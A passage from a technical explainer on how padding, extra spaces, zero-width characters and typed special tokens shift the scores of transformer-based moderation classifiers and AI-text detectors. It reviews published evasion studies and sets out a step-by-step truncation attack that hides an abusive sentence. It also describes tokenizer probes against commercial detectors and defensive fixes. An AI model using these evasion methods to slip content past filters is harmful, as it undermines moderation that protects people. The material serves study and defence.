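δ(k) = average over prompts x and layers l of cos(xˡ, xˡ₍ₖ₎)

Here xˡ is the vector for prompt x at layer l, and xˡ₍ₖ₎ is the corresponding vector with k padding tokens in front of the prompt. A lower value means the padding changed the vectors more. Similarity fell most in the two Llama 2 models, the smallest first-generation Qwen model and the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

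The models' generated text showed a similar pattern. Himelstein and colleagues compared the models' answers to 128 questions with reference answers, measuring shared words and similarity of meaning. Quality dropped sharply once four padding tokens were added in both Llama 2 models and the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Two other Qwen models also got much worse. The Gemma models kept their quality at every amount of padding and sometimes improved.

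The change can be abrupt. Given the question "Are you a human?", the smaller Llama 2 model produced a sensible answer with up to four padding tokens, an empty answer with eight, and a string of unrelated words and numbers with sixteen.

All these models encode the distance between tokens instead of using a separate vector for each position. Padding in front of a prompt doesn't change the distances between its words, so attention is the more likely cause of the damage. The study did not separate the effects of attention and position, and it did not test padding in the middle of a prompt, where the distances would change too.

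The evidence for classifiers is indirect, because the models in this study generated text. A generator uses each token it produces to choose the next one, so an early error can spread through the whole answer. A classifier computes its score only once, so errors can't spread this way. But when a message's score is close to the threshold, changing its label can take a much smaller shift than making an answer incoherent.

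Himelstein and colleagues also measured how clearly the models' vectors separated 128 harmless prompts from 128 harmful ones, the kind of separation a classification head depends on. Padding reduced the separation slightly in most models, but they found no clear relationship between the amount of padding and how much the separation shrank. If classifiers behave the same way, padding would move individual messages without making the two groups much harder to tell apart overall.

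In the other test, models answered multiple-choice questions about people, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. The text didn't contain the answer, so the correct choice was that it couldn't be determined. Llama 3.1 8B gave these answers:

| Padding tokens | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Grandfather |
| 1 or 2 | Can't be determined |
| 4 or 8 | Grandfather |
| 16 | Grandson |
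| 32 or 64 | Grandfather |
| 128 | Can't be determined, by the study's classification |

The researchers chose this example to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how often answers change. It does show that the answer can switch back and forth as padding increases. An operator who tests only 1 and 128 padding tokens could get the same answer both times and miss the changes in between.

An operator can't infer from Gemma's resilience in this study that a classifier built on Gemma is safe, because fine-tuning changes the model and adds a new classification head. The operator also can't assume that the damage to Llama 2 would carry over to BERT or RoBERTa, which read in both directions and pool at the first token.

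### Building the mask and pooling position from lengths

It is more reliable to record each text's token count before adding padding, and to use that count for both the mask and the pooling position. The software then never has to rely on a token's ID to determine whether the user or the system added it.

With padding on the right, the calculation takes four lines in PyTorch:

```python
lengths = torch.tensor([len(ids) for ids in token_lists])
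columns = torch.arange(int(lengths.max()))
mask = (columns < lengths[:, None]).long()
last = lengths - 1
```

`token_lists` holds each text's token IDs after any truncation, including the special tokens that the system inserts. Suppose the text is `a b c P d e f` and the longest text in the batch has nine tokens. With padding on the right, the length is 7, the mask is seven ones followed by two zeros, and the pooling position is 6 (counting from zero), which holds `f`. With padding on the left, the ones are at the end of the mask, and every text's last token is at the end of its row.

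vLLM's GPT-2 classifier uses the last token, and one version of vLLM's pooling code finds it by adding up the recorded lengths of the texts. If a batch contains texts of 7 and 4 tokens, the running totals are 7 and 11, so the last tokens are at positions 6 and 10, counting from 0. A later version stores the positions of each text's first and last tokens along with the batch. Modular's *batch_padded_tokens_and_mask* documents a function that takes unpadded texts and returns the padded batch and its mask together.

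Hugging Face's classifier takes more work to fix because, although it accepts an attention mask, its rule for finding the rightmost token uses the padding token's ID instead. The code computes raw values at every position before selecting one, so an operator can run the inner model, apply the classification head and use each text's recorded length to select the value at its last token. For a service with little traffic, it is simpler to process one text at a time without padding and leave the padding token undefined in the model's configuration. The classifier then reads the last token of each text.

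Hugging Face has made a similar correction elsewhere. Its text-generation software used to warn operators about right-padding whenever a row ended with the padding token's ID. This caused false warnings for the language model Qwen3, which uses ID 151643 for more than one special token. *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*, a change to Transformers, made the check use the attention mask when one is available.

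Changing the pooling position can affect ordinary messages if the classifier's tokenizer adds an end-of-text token that also serves as padding. The rightmost rule skips that token and uses the position of the last word, while the length method uses the position of the end-of-text token. To keep the position the classifier was trained with, an operator can subtract two from the length instead of one. Similarly, RoBERTa's position numbers should start at 2 when they are counted from the length, because the model was trained with that offset.

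The length method keeps typed padding from cutting off part of a message, but the model then reads that padding as part of the text, and a causal classifier pools at the padding marker if it comes last. In `a b c d e f P`, where P is typed padding, the older rules all choose f, while the length method chooses P. A mask built from token numbers would hide P from attention, but it would also hide genuine end-of-text tokens wherever padding and end-of-text share a number, and it would leave other typed special tokens visible to the model. The operator should combine the length method with the tokenizer settings that turn typed markers into plain text, so that every special token in the row comes from the system.

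## How spaces and invisible characters change the score

A typed marker becomes a special token only if the tokenizer recognises it. But anyone can type a space, and every tokenizer has some rule for handling spaces. Whether an extra space changes the score depends first on that rule.

### How tokenizers treat a space

BERT's tokenizer uses spaces only to separate words, so one space and five spaces between two words give the same tokens. It also splits around punctuation, so a comma becomes a separate token with or without a space before it.

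GPT-2 and RoBERTa attach a space to a following punctuation mark just as they do to a word. If there are two spaces between words, the second attaches to the next word and the first becomes a separate token.

SentencePiece treats a space as an ordinary character and replaces it with a visible symbol, ▁, before splitting the text into pieces. Its default settings reduce a run of spaces to one, so doubling a space has no effect, but adding a space where there was none still changes the pieces.

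Cai and Cui (2023), in *Evade ChatGPT Detectors via a Single Space*, changed "charge," to "charge ," in a text about the structure of the atom. In the middle of a sentence, the three kinds of tokenizer cut the two versions like this:

| Tokenizer | "charge," | "charge ," |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (WordPiece) | `charge` `,` | `charge` `,` |
| RoBERTa (byte-level BPE) | `Ġcharge` `,` | `Ġcharge` `Ġ,` |
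| XLM-RoBERTa (SentencePiece) | `▁charge` `,` | `▁charge` `▁,` or `▁charge` `▁` `,` |

XLM-RoBERTa is a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. The result in its last cell depends on whether its vocabulary has a single token that combines a space and a comma.

In RoBERTa, "Hello, world!" becomes the token IDs 0, 31414, 6, 232, 328, 2, where 0 and 2 mark the start and end. Adding a space before the comma changes only the 6, which becomes 2156. Cai and Cui call this replacement of a common token "token mutation". They list similar pairs for other punctuation marks, such as 4 and 479 for the full stop and 35 and 4832 for the colon.

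BERT's rule doesn't protect against a space inside a word. BERT's tokenizer treats "Char ge" as two words, and so do the other two.

### A zero-width character inside a word

*Fall of Giants* (2021) lists 24 zero-width characters that can disturb tokenization, including the zero-width space (U+200B). Attackers used such characters before anyone studied their effect on language models. In late 2018, the security team Avanan found phishing messages that got past the checks in Microsoft's Office 365 because their malicious web addresses had zero-width characters in the middle.

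If someone puts a zero-width space between "char" and "ge", a reader still sees "charge", but the tokens depend on the software:

| Tokenizer | Result for "charge" with a zero-width space |
|---|---|
| BERT with its standard cleaning step | `charge`, as before |
| WordPiece without that step | One unknown token for the whole word |
| Byte-level BPE | `char`, one to three tokens for the invisible character, `ge` |
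| SentencePiece with its default cleaning rules | Two words, because the rules turn the character into an ordinary space |

BERT's cleaning step deletes control and formatting characters, including the zero-width space. Without that step, WordPiece can't build "charge" from its vocabulary when a zero-width space splits the word. A byte-level tokenizer can represent the character's three bytes, but the two halves of the word are still separated, so the model doesn't receive the token for "charge".

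*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of systems that check claims against evidence, describes how invisible characters lie outside the model's vocabulary, so the tokenizer produces either an unknown token or the wrong pieces. An operator can see which happens by comparing the token IDs for a word with and without the character.

### Rare tokens and learned spacing

One reason new tokens can change a score is that the classifier may have had little training on them. It learned what a common word or comma contributes to the score, but the edit replaces that token with a rare one. For example, when a hateful word is split into two unusual pieces, the classifier no longer receives the vector it associates with hate.

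The classifier may also have learned to use spacing to predict the label. If people in the training data often put a space before a comma and the AI system never did, that space is good evidence of a human writer. The token for a space and comma may then be familiar to the classifier, and adding it to AI text works because the classifier has learned to associate it with human writing.

The two causes need different fixes. Training on split words exposes the classifier to the odd pieces that splitting produces. To stop the classifier relying on spacing, the developer has to make each spacing pattern equally common under both labels, or make spacing uniform before classification.

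One way to separate the causes is to train one copy of a classifier on the original texts and another on the same texts with uniform spacing, then make the same edit to the test messages for both. The second copy can't have learned spacing as a sign, so any change in its scores comes from unfamiliar tokens. Retraining experiments on hate speech come closest to this comparison.

### Spaces that split or join words

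In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research. Two used short runs of characters and were trained on Wikipedia comments, of which 13,590 were personal attacks and 102,274 were ordinary. The other five used whole words and were trained on collections of about 2,400 to 25,000 tweets.

These classifiers are older than BERT. The five word-based ones replaced every word outside their vocabulary with the same unknown token. The researchers edited the hateful test messages in two ways. One edit split each content word in two at a random point, which usually turned one known word into two unknown tokens. The other deleted every space, which turned the whole message into a single unknown token.

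The table gives the F1 score for the hateful messages. F1 combines the share of hateful messages that the classifier caught with the share of flagged messages that were hateful, and the best possible score is 1. "Retrained" means the researchers trained the classifier again after adding edited copies of the training texts.

| Classifier and data | Original | Words split | Split, retrained | Spaces deleted | Deleted, retrained |
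|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Small neural network, characters, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| CNN+GRU, words, Twitter set T1* | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CNN+GRU, words, Twitter set T2 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CNN+GRU, words, Twitter set T3 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
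| LSTM, words, Twitter set T2 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression, words, Twitter set T1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

CNN+GRU and LSTM are neural networks that were common before BERT. Splitting words greatly weakened all five word-based classifiers but did not weaken the character-based ones.

Retraining on split words, a form of adversarial training, brought the word-based classifiers back to within 0.06 to 0.10 of their original scores. Gröndahl and colleagues had expected it to help only a little because words can be split in so many combinations. "Charge" can split at five points, so ten words of that length can split in 5¹⁰ ways, or nearly ten million. Retraining probably helped more than expected because a classifier doesn't need to see every combination. The five ways of splitting "charge" produce only ten pieces, and the classifier can learn each piece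 separately.

The edited copies came from both hateful and ordinary texts, so a split word gave no information about the label. The classifier still recovered, which suggests that unfamiliar tokens caused most of the damage.

A classifier can also learn to treat the unknown token itself as a sign of the label. Gröndahl and colleagues ran offensive but not hateful tweets through five of the classifiers. The CNN+GRU trained on set T3 correctly labelled 89 per cent of them not hateful, while the others managed between 23 and 40 per cent. The researchers found that over 40 per cent of the words in a typical sentence were unknown to this classifier and that it associated the unknown token with ordinary speech, so its high result was misleading. Splitting words, which fills a message with unknown tokens, lowered its score from 0.69 to 0.08. The score of the same design trained on set T2 fell only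 to 0.43.

Removing the spaces turned each message into one long word that would never occur again, so retraining did not help word-based classifiers, but it did restore the performance of character-based ones. A reader can still work out the message but will certainly notice the missing spaces. The researchers judged that a hateful writer would accept this.

In one test, researchers deleted the spaces from nine sentences and added the word "love" to each. Google's Perspective service had rated the original sentences between 0.88 and 0.99 for toxicity. After the changes, every rating fell below 0.40, the upper limit for "unlikely to be considered toxic". The test doesn't show how much of the drop came from deleting the spaces and how much from adding "love".

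Visible spaces do less damage to classifiers built on language models, which split an unfamiliar word into pieces instead of discarding it. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID*, a collection of more than six million texts for testing detectors of AI-written text. It covers 11 language models, eight kinds of writing and 11 edits, one of which adds spaces between characters. They made only a small share of the possible changes in each text and checked by hand that the edits were inconspicuous.

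For each detector they set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human-written texts, then measured the percentage of AI-written texts it caught:

| Detector | Unedited | Spaces added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on GPT-2 text | 56.7 | 40.1 | −16.6 |
| RADAR | 70.9 | 66.1 | −4.8 |
| GLTR | 62.6 | 45.8 | −16.8 |
| Binoculars | 79.6 | 70.1 | −9.5 |
| GPTZero | 66.5 | 66.2 | −0.3 |
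| Originality | 85.0 | 84.9 | −0.1 |

RADAR is a trained classifier like the RoBERTa detector, but its developers used adversarial training, and it lost less than a third as much. GLTR and Binoculars measure how predictable the text is to a language model, without any labelled training. Results for the commercial services GPTZero and Originality barely changed, but their developers don't publish enough detail to show whether the services remove the spaces before scoring or were trained on text that contains them. The figures also don't separate the effect of rare tokens from the effect of spacing patterns the detectors learned, because they only compare edited and unedited text on detectors that nobody retrained.

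### Spaces a reader would overlook

One space before a comma is much harder to spot than a split word. Cai and Cui added one before a random comma in every paragraph of AI-written answers and tested three detectors on them in June 2023. ChatGPT wrote the answers to three sets of questions: 100 from the instruction collection Alpaca, 80 from the test set for the chatbot Vicuna, and 218 from the test set for WizardLM. A fourth set consisted of Alpaca questions with existing answers by GPT-4.

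GPTZero and HelloSimpleAI, a classifier built on RoBERTa, classified about 20 per cent of the original answers as human writing. With the extra spaces, that rose to nearly 100 per cent. Both detectors classified one edited answer as human even though it began "As an AI language model ,". The spaces did not work against the third detector, MPU.

Cai and Cui then tried other spacing changes on HelloSimpleAI with the Vicuna questions. Adding a space before a colon cut its accuracy from 81.3 to 9.4 per cent. Using a different token for a quotation mark cut it from 81.0 to 33.4 per cent, and adding an extra space between words cut it from 80.8 to 9.6 per cent.

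The researchers explain the HelloSimpleAI result by saying that a token rare in AI-written text replaces the ordinary comma. That explanation fits both causes. The token could be so unfamiliar that the score becomes unreliable, or the detector could have learned from its training data to treat the token as a sign of human writing. The consistent move towards "human" makes the second cause more plausible, since an unreliable score might move either way. To tell which cause was responsible, the researchers would have needed to count such commas in HelloSimpleAI's training texts or retrain it with uniform spacing.

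GPTZero worked differently. It used perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, and burstiness, which measures how much perplexity varies within the text. For N tokens,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity. A space before a comma has a probability close to zero, so Cai and Cui argue that it makes the perplexity high.

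This effect is larger in shorter texts. Suppose the edit lowers one token's probability from 0.5 to 0.00001, a factor of 50,000. In a 200-token text with a perplexity of 10, the new perplexity is 10 × 50,000^(1/200), or about 10.6. In a 20-token sentence with the same initial perplexity, it is 10 × 50,000^(1/20), or about 17.2. One odd comma therefore hardly changes the perplexity of a long answer but clearly raises that of the sentence containing it. That would raise burstiness, which may explain the result better than perplexity alone.

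These figures describe services as they were in 2023. GPTZero lost almost nothing in the RAID tests a year later, but the edit there was different, so this doesn't prove that its developers had fixed the problem. Perspective had also changed. In 2017, typos and spacing changes had cut its toxicity rating for one sentence to 0.20, but when Gröndahl and colleagues repeated them, the rating was 0.94.

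In *IndicDetect*, Devalla, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI-text detectors on Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. Their collection has 84,000 texts: 12,000 by people, 36,000 by three language models (GPT-4.1, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2), and 36,000 edited versions of the AI-written texts. They trained or calibrated the detectors on unedited text and used the edited versions only in testing.

They report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random AI-written text a higher score than a random human-written one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing.

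| Detector | Telugu, unedited | Telugu, spaces changed | Tamil, unedited | Tamil, spaces changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 83.47 | 65.28 | 84.11 | 74.93 |
| Binoculars | 86.22 | 56.63 | 89.92 | 81.30 |
| Log-Likelihood | 84.90 | 71.88 | 80.35 | 67.61 |
| Log-Rank | 83.56 | 72.01 | 77.91 | 65.74 |
| LRR | 55.13 | 63.63 | 47.13 | 46.75 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-Base | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.97 |
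| XLM-RoBERTa-Large | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.97 |

The first five detectors rely on how predictable the text is to a language model. Four of them got much worse in both languages, and the fifth, LRR, was close to guessing even before the edit. The two XLM-RoBERTa classifiers, which the researchers had fine-tuned on labelled examples, hardly changed. The eighth detector, a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model, fell from 99.41 to 98.67 in Tamil.

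A classifier's AUROC can stay high even when an edit flips its labels. In Tamil, the same edit lowered XLM-RoBERTa-Large's F1 score, averaged over both labels, from 94.15 to 71.68. The classifier still ranked nearly every AI-written text above the human-written ones, but its threshold no longer separated the two groups correctly. An operator who uses labels should check errors at the threshold in use as well as AUROC.

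These results are hard to interpret because Devalla and colleagues describe the edit in two different ways. In one place they say it adds and deletes spaces at a rate of about 20 per cent to break up tokens, and in another they say it lengthens existing gaps. XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer reduces a longer gap to a single space, so lengthening gaps would leave its tokens unchanged. Since F1 fell, either the edit did more than lengthen gaps or something else differed between the two tests.

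The Hindi figures look doubtful. For four of the five predictability-based detectors, the AUROC after the edit is within 0.03 of the value for unedited text. It also matches, to two decimal places, the same detectors' results in a separate test on unedited text from different language models. Since the same edit made detection much worse in Telugu and Tamil, the Hindi figures may be a copying error, and they add little evidence about the edit's effect.

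Developers now also combine cleaning with adversarial training. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector trained on 398,834 AI-written and 131,700 human-written texts from RAID. The AI-written texts were drawn from across RAID's edits. A table of the detector's preprocessing steps lists whitespace changes as "fully neutralised". A program can do this for wider gaps by reducing them to one space, but this can't repair "char ge", because the space there looks like any other gap between words.

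### Invisible characters

An invisible character can split a word with the same effect on a classifier as a visible split, but readers can't see it. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) studied four kinds of change across language software: invisible characters, look-alike letters, characters that reverse the direction of the text, and characters that delete neighbouring characters on the screen.

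*Fact-Saboteurs* applied these methods to a BERT classifier that judges whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The attacker could see only the classifier's raw output scores, not the model itself. A search program kept a pool of edited versions, combined the better ones and looked for the version with the lowest raw score for the correct label, within a limit on the number of changes. The program often changed names and main verbs, the words that most affected the judgement.

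That experiment mixed invisible characters with look-alike letters. BERT's standard cleaning step deletes zero-width characters but keeps a Cyrillic "е" in an English word, so the look-alikes may have caused much of the effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show that zero-width characters alone can fool a BERT classifier.

Character edits have since become routine in tests of AI-text detectors. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024), for example, includes tests with invisible formatting characters, with at most one edit per word.

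Invisible characters also have to reach the classifier, and some websites and apps remove them on the way. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that invisible characters and look-alike letters both survived delivery by SMS and by RCS, its newer replacement, and that the messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. The researchers tested both on spam detectors, along with some visible edits, but tested no other edits that a reader can't see. Someone who runs a spam filter therefore can't rely on the phone network to remove these characters first.

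### When extra spaces push text past the limit

Many classifiers accept at most 512 tokens, and the software usually cuts off the end of a longer message. Any space that survives tokenization counts toward that limit, so a user can add enough spaces to get part of a message cut off without changing any of its words.

Take a RoBERTa classifier with a limit of 512. The start and end tokens leave 510 places for the message. Suppose a message has 400 tokens and the abusive sentence is the last 40. The user doubles the space in 150 of the gaps before that sentence:

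1. Each doubled gap adds one token, so the message grows to 550.
2. The software keeps the first 510 and drops the last 40.
3. Those 40 tokens are the abusive sentence, which never contributes to the score.

Most web pages show a doubled space as a single one, so readers see the original message, including the abusive sentence at the end. In this case the classifier's input doesn't contain that sentence, so the classifier hasn't misjudged it, and adversarial training on spacing wouldn't help.

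The same extra spaces have no effect on a BERT classifier or one that uses SentencePiece with default settings, because both tokenizers discard them. Some newer byte-level tokenizers have single tokens for long runs of spaces, so a user would have to spread the spaces over many gaps, as in this example, instead of typing them all in one place.

Zero-width characters use up the limit faster. The RAID collection includes an edit that inserts a zero-width space at every other character. A message of 600 characters might normally take about 130 tokens. The edit adds 300 invisible characters and breaks the text into about 300 pairs. A byte-level tokenizer needs at least one token for each pair and each invisible character, or about 600 in total. If its vocabulary has no merged token for the zero-width space, the invisible characters alone can take up to 900. At 600 tokens, a classifier with room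 for 510 would not process the last 15 per cent of the message, which looks no longer than before.

Length may also have affected the IndicDetect results. The fine-tuned detectors had a limit of 512 tokens, and every text had at least 400. An edit that added about a hundred tokens would have pushed some of the text past the limit, and we can't tell from the published scores whether they changed because text was cut off or because the remaining tokens were different.

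An operator can find truncated messages by recording each message's token count before truncation and comparing it with the limit. Messages with far more tokens than expected for their visible length are worth inspecting. The operator can also split long messages into overlapping parts, classify each part, and use the highest score to decide the label, but this multiplies the compute needed and gives an innocent message more chances of a false alarm.

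### Whether a different tokenizer would help

The tokenizer determines which edits reach the model. BERT's tokenizer removes the effect of a doubled space or a space before a comma, so the classifier can't learn to treat either as a sign of the label. But the classifier also can't use spacing where it is informative, for example in program code or in spam with an unusual layout.

Unigram chooses the most probable split of a word, so it may cut "char" and "ge" into more sensible pieces than BPE would, but it can't rejoin them into "charge". A developer can also make Unigram vary its splits during training, so that the model trains on the same word in different pieces. This should make the model less sensitive to unusual splits.

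The evidence for Unigram is indirect. Classifiers built on XLM-RoBERTa, which uses Unigram, kept an almost perfect AUROC in the IndicDetect tests. The fine-tuned Qwen classifier, which uses byte-level BPE, did nearly as well. The models also differ in size, reading direction and training method, so the comparison is weak evidence about Unigram itself.

The evidence for character models is stronger. In the hate-speech experiments, splitting words had no effect on them. Gröndahl and colleagues also removed all spaces from the training texts and test messages, so that adding or deleting spaces could make no difference. F1 fell only from 0.75 to 0.74 for one classifier and to 0.72 for the other. Removing all spaces isn't possible with word-based classifiers, which need spaces to find the words.

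But the comparison with word-based classifiers wasn't quite fair. Both character-based classifiers were trained on Wikipedia comments, which averaged 84 words, while all the word-based ones were trained on tweets, which averaged 20. A longer text leaves a classifier more evidence after an edit. The character-based classifiers were also simple models that counted short runs of letters, so the result may not hold for a large language model that takes characters as input.

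Byte models take the bytes of the text as input, without merging them into larger tokens. They have no unknown token and no rare pieces. A zero-width space inside "charge" adds three bytes but leaves the original six unchanged. That should reduce the problem of unfamiliar tokens, although the studies of spacing described here didn't test a byte model.

The main drawback of character and byte models is that they produce longer sequences. "Different LMs possess different tokenizers." has eight tokens in RoBERTa and 43 in a character or byte model. Attention compares every position with every other, so the number of comparisons rises from 64 to 1,849, about 29 times as many. Within a limit of 512 positions, a byte model could read about 11 sentences of this length and RoBERTa about 63. Hindi, Telugu and Tamil letters take three bytes each, so byte sequences are even longer in those languages.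 Extra spaces and invisible characters also count toward the limit, so an operator who switches to a byte model needs a much higher limit to avoid making truncation worse.

A classifier built on either kind of model could learn to treat spacing as a sign of the label. A byte model receives every space in the text and could learn from its training data to associate a space before a comma with human writing, just as a RoBERTa detector could.

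Changing the tokenizer also means changing the language model, because each row of the model's embedding table corresponds to a token in one particular vocabulary. An operator would have to choose a different model, fine-tune it and set a new threshold. For a classifier already in use, cleaning the spaces and invisible characters before tokenization and retraining on examples with split words in both classes takes less work.

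## What an outsider can infer from changes in the score

An outsider who can see a classifier's scores can learn from an edit even when the label stays the same. They can narrow down which tokenizer the classifier uses by adding spaces or typed markers to the text and comparing the scores. Most language models come with a particular tokenizer, so the tokenizer is also a clue to the model.

*Discover AI Model Family*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, describes how an adversary can categorise a model by sending it carefully constructed examples and analysing the responses. Knowing the category helps the adversary choose and tailor later attacks. Meng and colleagues applied this technique to tokenizers and believe they were the first to do so.

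### Comparing two inputs

In a tokenizer inference attack, the attacker compares the classifier's scores for two inputs that one candidate tokenizer treats alike and others don't. Matching scores are evidence for that candidate. Meng and colleagues describe two ways to make such a pair.

The padding probe adds one or more copies of RoBERTa's padding marker to the end of a text. RoBERTa should ignore the marker, while BERT and GPT-2 process it as ordinary text, so an unchanged score suggests that the classifier uses RoBERTa.

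The space probe replaces a space with the symbol that a particular tokenizer uses for spaces. Llama 2's tokenizer uses ▁, which looks like an underscore:

| Input | Llama 2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Space spoof | `▁Space` `▁spo` `of` | `Space` `s` `##po` `##of` |
| Space▁spoof | `▁Space` `▁spo` `of` | One unknown token |

Llama 2's tokenizer produces the same tokens for these two inputs. If the score changes between them, the classifier doesn't use that tokenizer, provided that the text arrives intact and the service gives stable scores.

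A changed score in the padding probe doesn't rule out RoBERTa in the same way. Even RoBERTa's own tokenizer gives the two inputs different tokens, so the scores match only if the attention mask hides the typed padding.

An unchanged score is weaker evidence than a changed one in both probes, because several tokenizers may treat the two inputs alike or the edit may never have reached the tokenizer.

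### Why a middling score shows changes best

A classifier with two labels computes its score from the difference between two raw values. If that difference changes by a small amount Δz, the score p changes by about

p × (1 − p) × Δz

At a score of 0.5, this is a quarter of Δz. At 0.999, it is about a thousandth of Δz, or 250 times less. The table shows what happens when an edit lowers the raw difference by 0.2:

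| Score before | Score after | Shown as whole percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.450 | 50 and 45 |
| 0.900 | 0.881 | 90 and 88 |
| 0.999 | 0.9988 | 100 and 100 |

The same edit clearly changes the score in the first row, but the change in the last row can't be seen if the website rounds its scores. Meng and colleagues therefore joined a human-written passage to an AI-written one to get a starting text with a middling score.

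This precaution matters less when a service returns unrounded scores. The example response in Sapling's *AI Detector API*, the documentation for a commercial detector of AI-written text, has a score with 16 decimal places, which is precise enough to show even the change in the last row. The documentation also warns that a document half written by a human and half by AI gets a low overall score, so joining two passages may no longer produce a middling score.

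### Other attacks with similar names

"Inference" can mean running a trained model or working out something hidden. An inference-time attack targets a model that is already running, rather than its training. The tokenizer inference attack and adding a space to flip a label are both inference-time attacks, but only the first is meant to work out something hidden.

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a developer used particular data in training. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) start with a published tokenizer. They train comparison tokenizers with and without a certain dataset and check which ones share more unusual tokens with the published one. One such token is "davidjl", which comes from a Reddit user's data and appears in OpenAI's tokenizers. Their method based on shared vocabulary reached an AUROC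 of 77.1 per cent against a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens.

In the attack on hidden classifiers, the outsider tries to identify an unknown tokenizer, not the developer's training data. A successful attack gives no evidence that a particular person's messages were in that data.

Model extraction has a different aim. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* defines extraction as making a working copy of a private model by collecting its answers and training another model on them.

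### The tests on Sapling and Scribbr

Meng and colleagues tried the attack on the free online demos of two commercial detectors, Sapling and Scribbr. They considered three candidate models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and made three edits: a space before punctuation marks, padding markers at the end of the text, and end-of-text markers at the front.

Sapling's score changed after the first and last of these edits but not after the padding markers. The researchers concluded that its tokenizer was sensitive to spaces, used RoBERTa's padding marker and did not use GPT-2's end-of-text token for padding. Of their three candidates, only RoBERTa met all these criteria. They claimed only that RoBERTa was a suitable substitute because the tokenizers seemed similar, not that Sapling had built its detector on RoBERTa.

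All three edits changed Scribbr's score, and the researchers could not find a matching tokenizer. They suspected that Scribbr used a detector based on how predictable the text is, perhaps combined with a trained classifier.

The software around a model matters as much as its tokenizer here. The expected results below follow from the rules for masks, positions and pooling described earlier:

| Classifier | Space before punctuation | Padding marker at end | End-of-text marker at front |
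|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Same | Changes | Changes |
| RoBERTa, typed padding masked | Changes | Same | Changes |
| RoBERTa, typed padding unmasked | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| GPT-2, end-of-text token used for padding | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| GPT-2, RoBERTa's padding marker added | Changes | Same | Changes |
| *Sapling's result* | Changed | Same | Changed |
| *Scribbr's result* | Changed | Changed | Changed |

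The GPT-2 rows assume that the classifier follows Hugging Face's rule of pooling at the last token that isn't padding. If the operator has given GPT-2 a padding token spelled like RoBERTa's, a padding marker typed at the end of the text therefore has no effect. A GPT-2 classifier set up this way fits Sapling's results as well as a RoBERTa classifier with masked padding does.

The unchanged score in Sapling's demo is less consistent with a RoBERTa classifier that uses Hugging Face's default mask, because that model would process padding tokens typed into the text. Sapling could still have used one if the padding changed the score too little to show in the demo.

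Scribbr's results in the table could also have a simpler explanation. A RoBERTa classifier that processes typed padding would react to all three edits, and so would an ordinary GPT-2 classifier. The results are also consistent with a detector based on predictability, but they don't show that Scribbr uses one.

After the tests, Meng and colleagues trained a substitute model for each of two datasets per service, using 2,000 queries each time. The Sapling queries cost $10.10 for one dataset and $10.15 for the other. With the help of the substitutes, their rewriting program produced these results:

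| Service and dataset | AI-written texts labelled human, unedited | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sapling, questions and answers | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Sapling, Wikipedia introductions | 2.6% | 57.8% |
| Scribbr, questions and answers | 1.8% | 78.5% |
| Scribbr, research abstracts | 0.8% | 65.8% |

The rewriting worked against Scribbr with RoBERTa as the substitute, even though Scribbr's tokenizer had not been matched. An operator therefore can't count on hiding the tokenizer to prevent this kind of attack.

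Scribbr has since updated its service, so its results also describe a detector that is no longer in use. It is unclear what model the current one uses. GPTZero, a competitor, describes Scribbr's detector as a wrapper around one from QuillBot, a writing-tool company with the same owner. QuillBot says its detector has a "custom model architecture", so it may not match any public model. According to Scribbr's help page, another company's detector, GoWinston, handles Dutch text, so probes in different languages could reach different tokenizers through the same web form.

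### Other explanations for Sapling's unchanged score

A web form may remove tag-like strings before the text reaches the tokenizer. In that case, the tokenizer receives the same text with or without the padding, so the padding probe leaves the score unchanged whichever tokenizer is used. It is unclear from Sapling's pages whether this happened. According to its API documentation, literal tags count as part of the text, but Sapling's *Top 5 AI Detection APIs* advertises support for HTML input and mentions that tags often need to be filtered out first. Both pages date from late 2026, more than a year after the test, and the researchers ran their probes on the online demo, which may have prepared text differently from the API.

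The end-of-text marker did change Sapling's score, which rules out a filter that deletes everything between angle brackets, since it would have removed both markers. But a filter that follows the rules of HTML would remove only the padding marker, because an HTML tag has to begin with a letter and the end-of-text marker has a vertical bar after its opening bracket.

Truncation could produce the same pattern. If the test text already filled the classifier's length limit, the software would cut off padding markers added at the end, so they would have no effect. End-of-text markers added at the front would push real words past the limit and change the score. A GPT-2 classifier without any padding token could give all three of Sapling's results in this way. Using a short test text avoids this problem.

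The results are not directly comparable because the two markers were at different ends of the text. In GPT-2, adding anything at the front shifts the position of every later word, so the score can change even if the mask hides the added token. The change in Sapling's score with the end-of-text marker therefore doesn't show that its classifier used another token for padding. The researchers could have made a fairer comparison by testing each marker at both ends.

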